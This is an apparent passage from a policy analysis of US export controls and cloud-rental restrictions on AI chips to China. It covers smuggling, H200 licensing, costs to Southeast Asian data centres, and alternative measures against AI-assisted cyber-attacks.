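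Some evidence suggests that tighter controls increase smuggling. When the United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, over $1 billion worth of AI chips reached the grey market within about three months, according to Financial Times reporting that Epoch AI cites. Grey-market demand seemed to fall when Washington first lifted the ban. Smuggled chips can cost up to twice the manufacturer's price and Nvidia will not repair them, but no cloud provider can switch them off.

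### Other clouds and more efficient training

Restricted customers cannot avoid the November rule by moving to a non-American cloud that uses controlled American chips, whoever owns the data centre. A provider using Chinese chips would be outside the rule, but China has few to spare for export.

The simplest legal alternative may be a data centre in the United States. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent American ones, and six months later the government imposed that kind of restriction. Tan thinks Chinese companies have so far preferred other countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily at home. A move to American data centres might therefore help Washington with surveillance, but it would not slow Chinese training. Capacity may be tight, however, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore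 renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* predicts limited allocations and queues for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarises a Reuters story in which three unnamed people said companies had asked data centres about reserving capacity before the rule arrived. Reserving capacity would not have helped them for long, since existing contracts above the threshold need a licence by February 2027.

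Developers can also get more from the chips they have. By ChinaTalk's figures, losing every rented chip would cut China's computing power by 36%. A developer facing that cut would have to make its training about 1.6 times as efficient to produce the same model. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, efficiency gains would offset the cut in about five months. American developers would benefit from better methods too, so Chinese companies could keep improving without necessarily closing the gap.

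### Chips the United States licenses for sale

China can also apply to buy some American chips. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally refuse a licence to sell chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The limit admits the H200 and AMD's MI325X but excludes the B200. To qualify, the exporter must certify that:

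- sales to China will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need
- shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from each shipment
- the buyer will check its customers and keep out unauthorised remote users.

The applicant must also list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence to companies that operate outside China but have a Chinese headquarters or parent. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for use in Shanghai than in Malaysia.

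BIS says the change serves American leadership in AI, and that the conditions should keep China from having more computing capacity than the United States. Earlier chip sales also had a trade motive. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that resuming Nvidia's sales to China was necessary to restart Chinese shipments of rare earths and magnets.

The January rule is hard to reconcile with the restriction on renting. King cites reports that the government caps licences at 75,000 H200s per customer. That many chips would have nearly 100 times the computing power that the same company can now rent without a licence. A rented chip is also easier to control, as Egan and Heim argued. If the danger is what Chinese companies might do with an H200, it makes little sense to prefer selling them the chip to renting it to them.

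The government can partly answer this by pointing out that before November, Chinese companies could rent unlimited numbers of Blackwell chips, even though it would not sell them any. Tan adds that closing off rentals gives Washington more bargaining power when it offers to sell chips slightly better than China's own. But the November threshold is based on total computing power, so it covers large rentals of H200s as well as Blackwells. BIS could remove most of the inconsistency by approving H200 rentals and refusing Blackwell rentals.

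These H200 sales may turn out to be small. ChinaTalk left the orders out of its count because they were unconfirmed and seemed to be held up by regulators, and Tan describes Beijing's response to the offer as lukewarm. The Institute for Security and Technology sees no sign that the policy is changing China's effort to build its own chips.

### Whether earlier controls slowed Chinese developers

Earlier controls have almost certainly reduced the number of chips in China. King projects that in 2026 China will own less than 5% as much computing power as the United States. *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026) introduces an interview in which The Information's Asia bureau chief discusses why DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than they can spend on computing power. Both companies would presumably buy more computing power if they were free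 to do so.

The effect on the models is harder to see. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the leading models by only months at cyber tasks. Caijing reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, came close to the leading American models in several tests and occasionally beat some of them.

The models from DeepSeek and Moonshot do not prove that the controls failed, because the controls had so many gaps. DeepSeek trained on American chips that it bought legally before the rules tightened, according to the Institute for Progress, which supports the controls. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot used rented chips and copied answers from Claude. Supporters of the November rule can reasonably argue that nobody has yet tested a control without a rental loophole. But the next control will have gaps too, and the record so far suggests that controls delay restricted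 developers by months.

### Who bears the cost

The November rule first affected Southeast Asia. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four newly restricted countries there, and that Dell and Super Micro told customers they could not deliver existing orders. Banks reportedly paused loans, and data centre operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

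The net loss should be smaller than that sum, because BIS may license some of the delayed business and operators can sell or rent the chips to somebody else. Shareholders and lenders who planned around a Chinese tenant could still lose heavily, because such tenants often sign for five to seven years, according to Tan. Caijing reports that data centres' contracted capacity in Johor grew from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to over 2.3 gigawatts.

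Huxiu's *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, predicts that lenders will reassess their loans and demand more protection. It also reports that Singapore is seeking trusted access to chips, Indonesia has promised to carry out the rule, and Malaysia is considering a law that would make data centres disclose their operators and chip imports. All three governments want the investment, so they may be cooperating as much to get licences as because they agree with the policy.

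Chip and cloud companies have a commercial interest in selling to Chinese customers. Nvidia argues that broad access keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Tan reports the opposing view that such access helps Chinese companies catch up with American ones, an argument that also suits the American AI developers who compete with them. The cloud companies do not discuss their Chinese customers, so it is difficult to check what they stand to lose. Some American providers may gain, because they are exempt from the new country licences that their Southeast Asian competitors need.

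In SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) support some restrictions but warn that badly designed ones damage American interests. They think politicians have not considered the consequences.

Retaliation could do more harm than the loss of rental income. When the United States extended its export controls to more Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted rare earth exports, partly in response and partly because of American tariffs. The two sides then agreed to a one-year truce. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need.

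### Measures aimed directly at attacks

Restricting rentals reduces cyber-attacks only if a Chinese developer loses access, fails to find a substitute and releases a weaker model, and if an attacker would have used that model. Other measures act on attacks much more directly. The table uses the four premises from the start: attackers use US clouds (1), the same clouds can train large models (2), such models help attackers (3), and identifying or excluding some foreign customers reduces the threat (4).

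| Measure | Premises it needs | How soon it could act |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting large rentals | 2, 3 and 4 | After February 2027 for existing contracts, and months later for new models |
| Closing abusive accounts faster | 1, and 4 only for customers caught in abuse | Within hours or days |
| Sanctions on criminal hosts | 1 where the host resells US servers, and 4 for named offenders | At once, after a long investigation |
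| Monitoring misuse of hosted models | 3 | During an attack |
| Early access for defenders | 3 | Within weeks, once users install the patches |

The case for restricting rentals does not depend on premise 1, because the restriction covers chips outside the United States, and it depends on premise 2 only for data centres abroad. It also requires that attackers depend on models that restricted companies train, which is more than premise 3 states.

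Closing accounts faster works even when the customer's identity is false. Suppose a criminal network needs 1,200 working IP addresses at all times, about the number that Funnull rented from Amazon in total. If each address lasts 30 days, the network must acquire 14,600 a year. If providers cut that to three days, it must acquire 146,000, which would require far more mules and stolen cards. Faster closure would make little difference to an attacker who can finish within an hour.

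Sanctions take effect immediately but need somebody to identify the host first, and Funnull's network survived them.

AI companies can detect misuse of hosted models while an attack is still going on, as Anthropic did in 2025. This detection doesn't depend on where anyone trains a model or rents a server. However, attackers can avoid it by switching to open-weight models, which nobody monitors.

Early access to models helps defenders even if nobody catches the attacker, because a patch protects its users whether the attacker uses a hosted, open-weight or stolen model. Patching is the slow step, so funding open-source maintainers would help as much as access to another model.

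Closing accounts and monitoring hosted models would not stop a state that trains its own model in secret. Restricting its access to chips might delay that model, but it would not help against attackers who already have the models they need. Only patching software would help against both.
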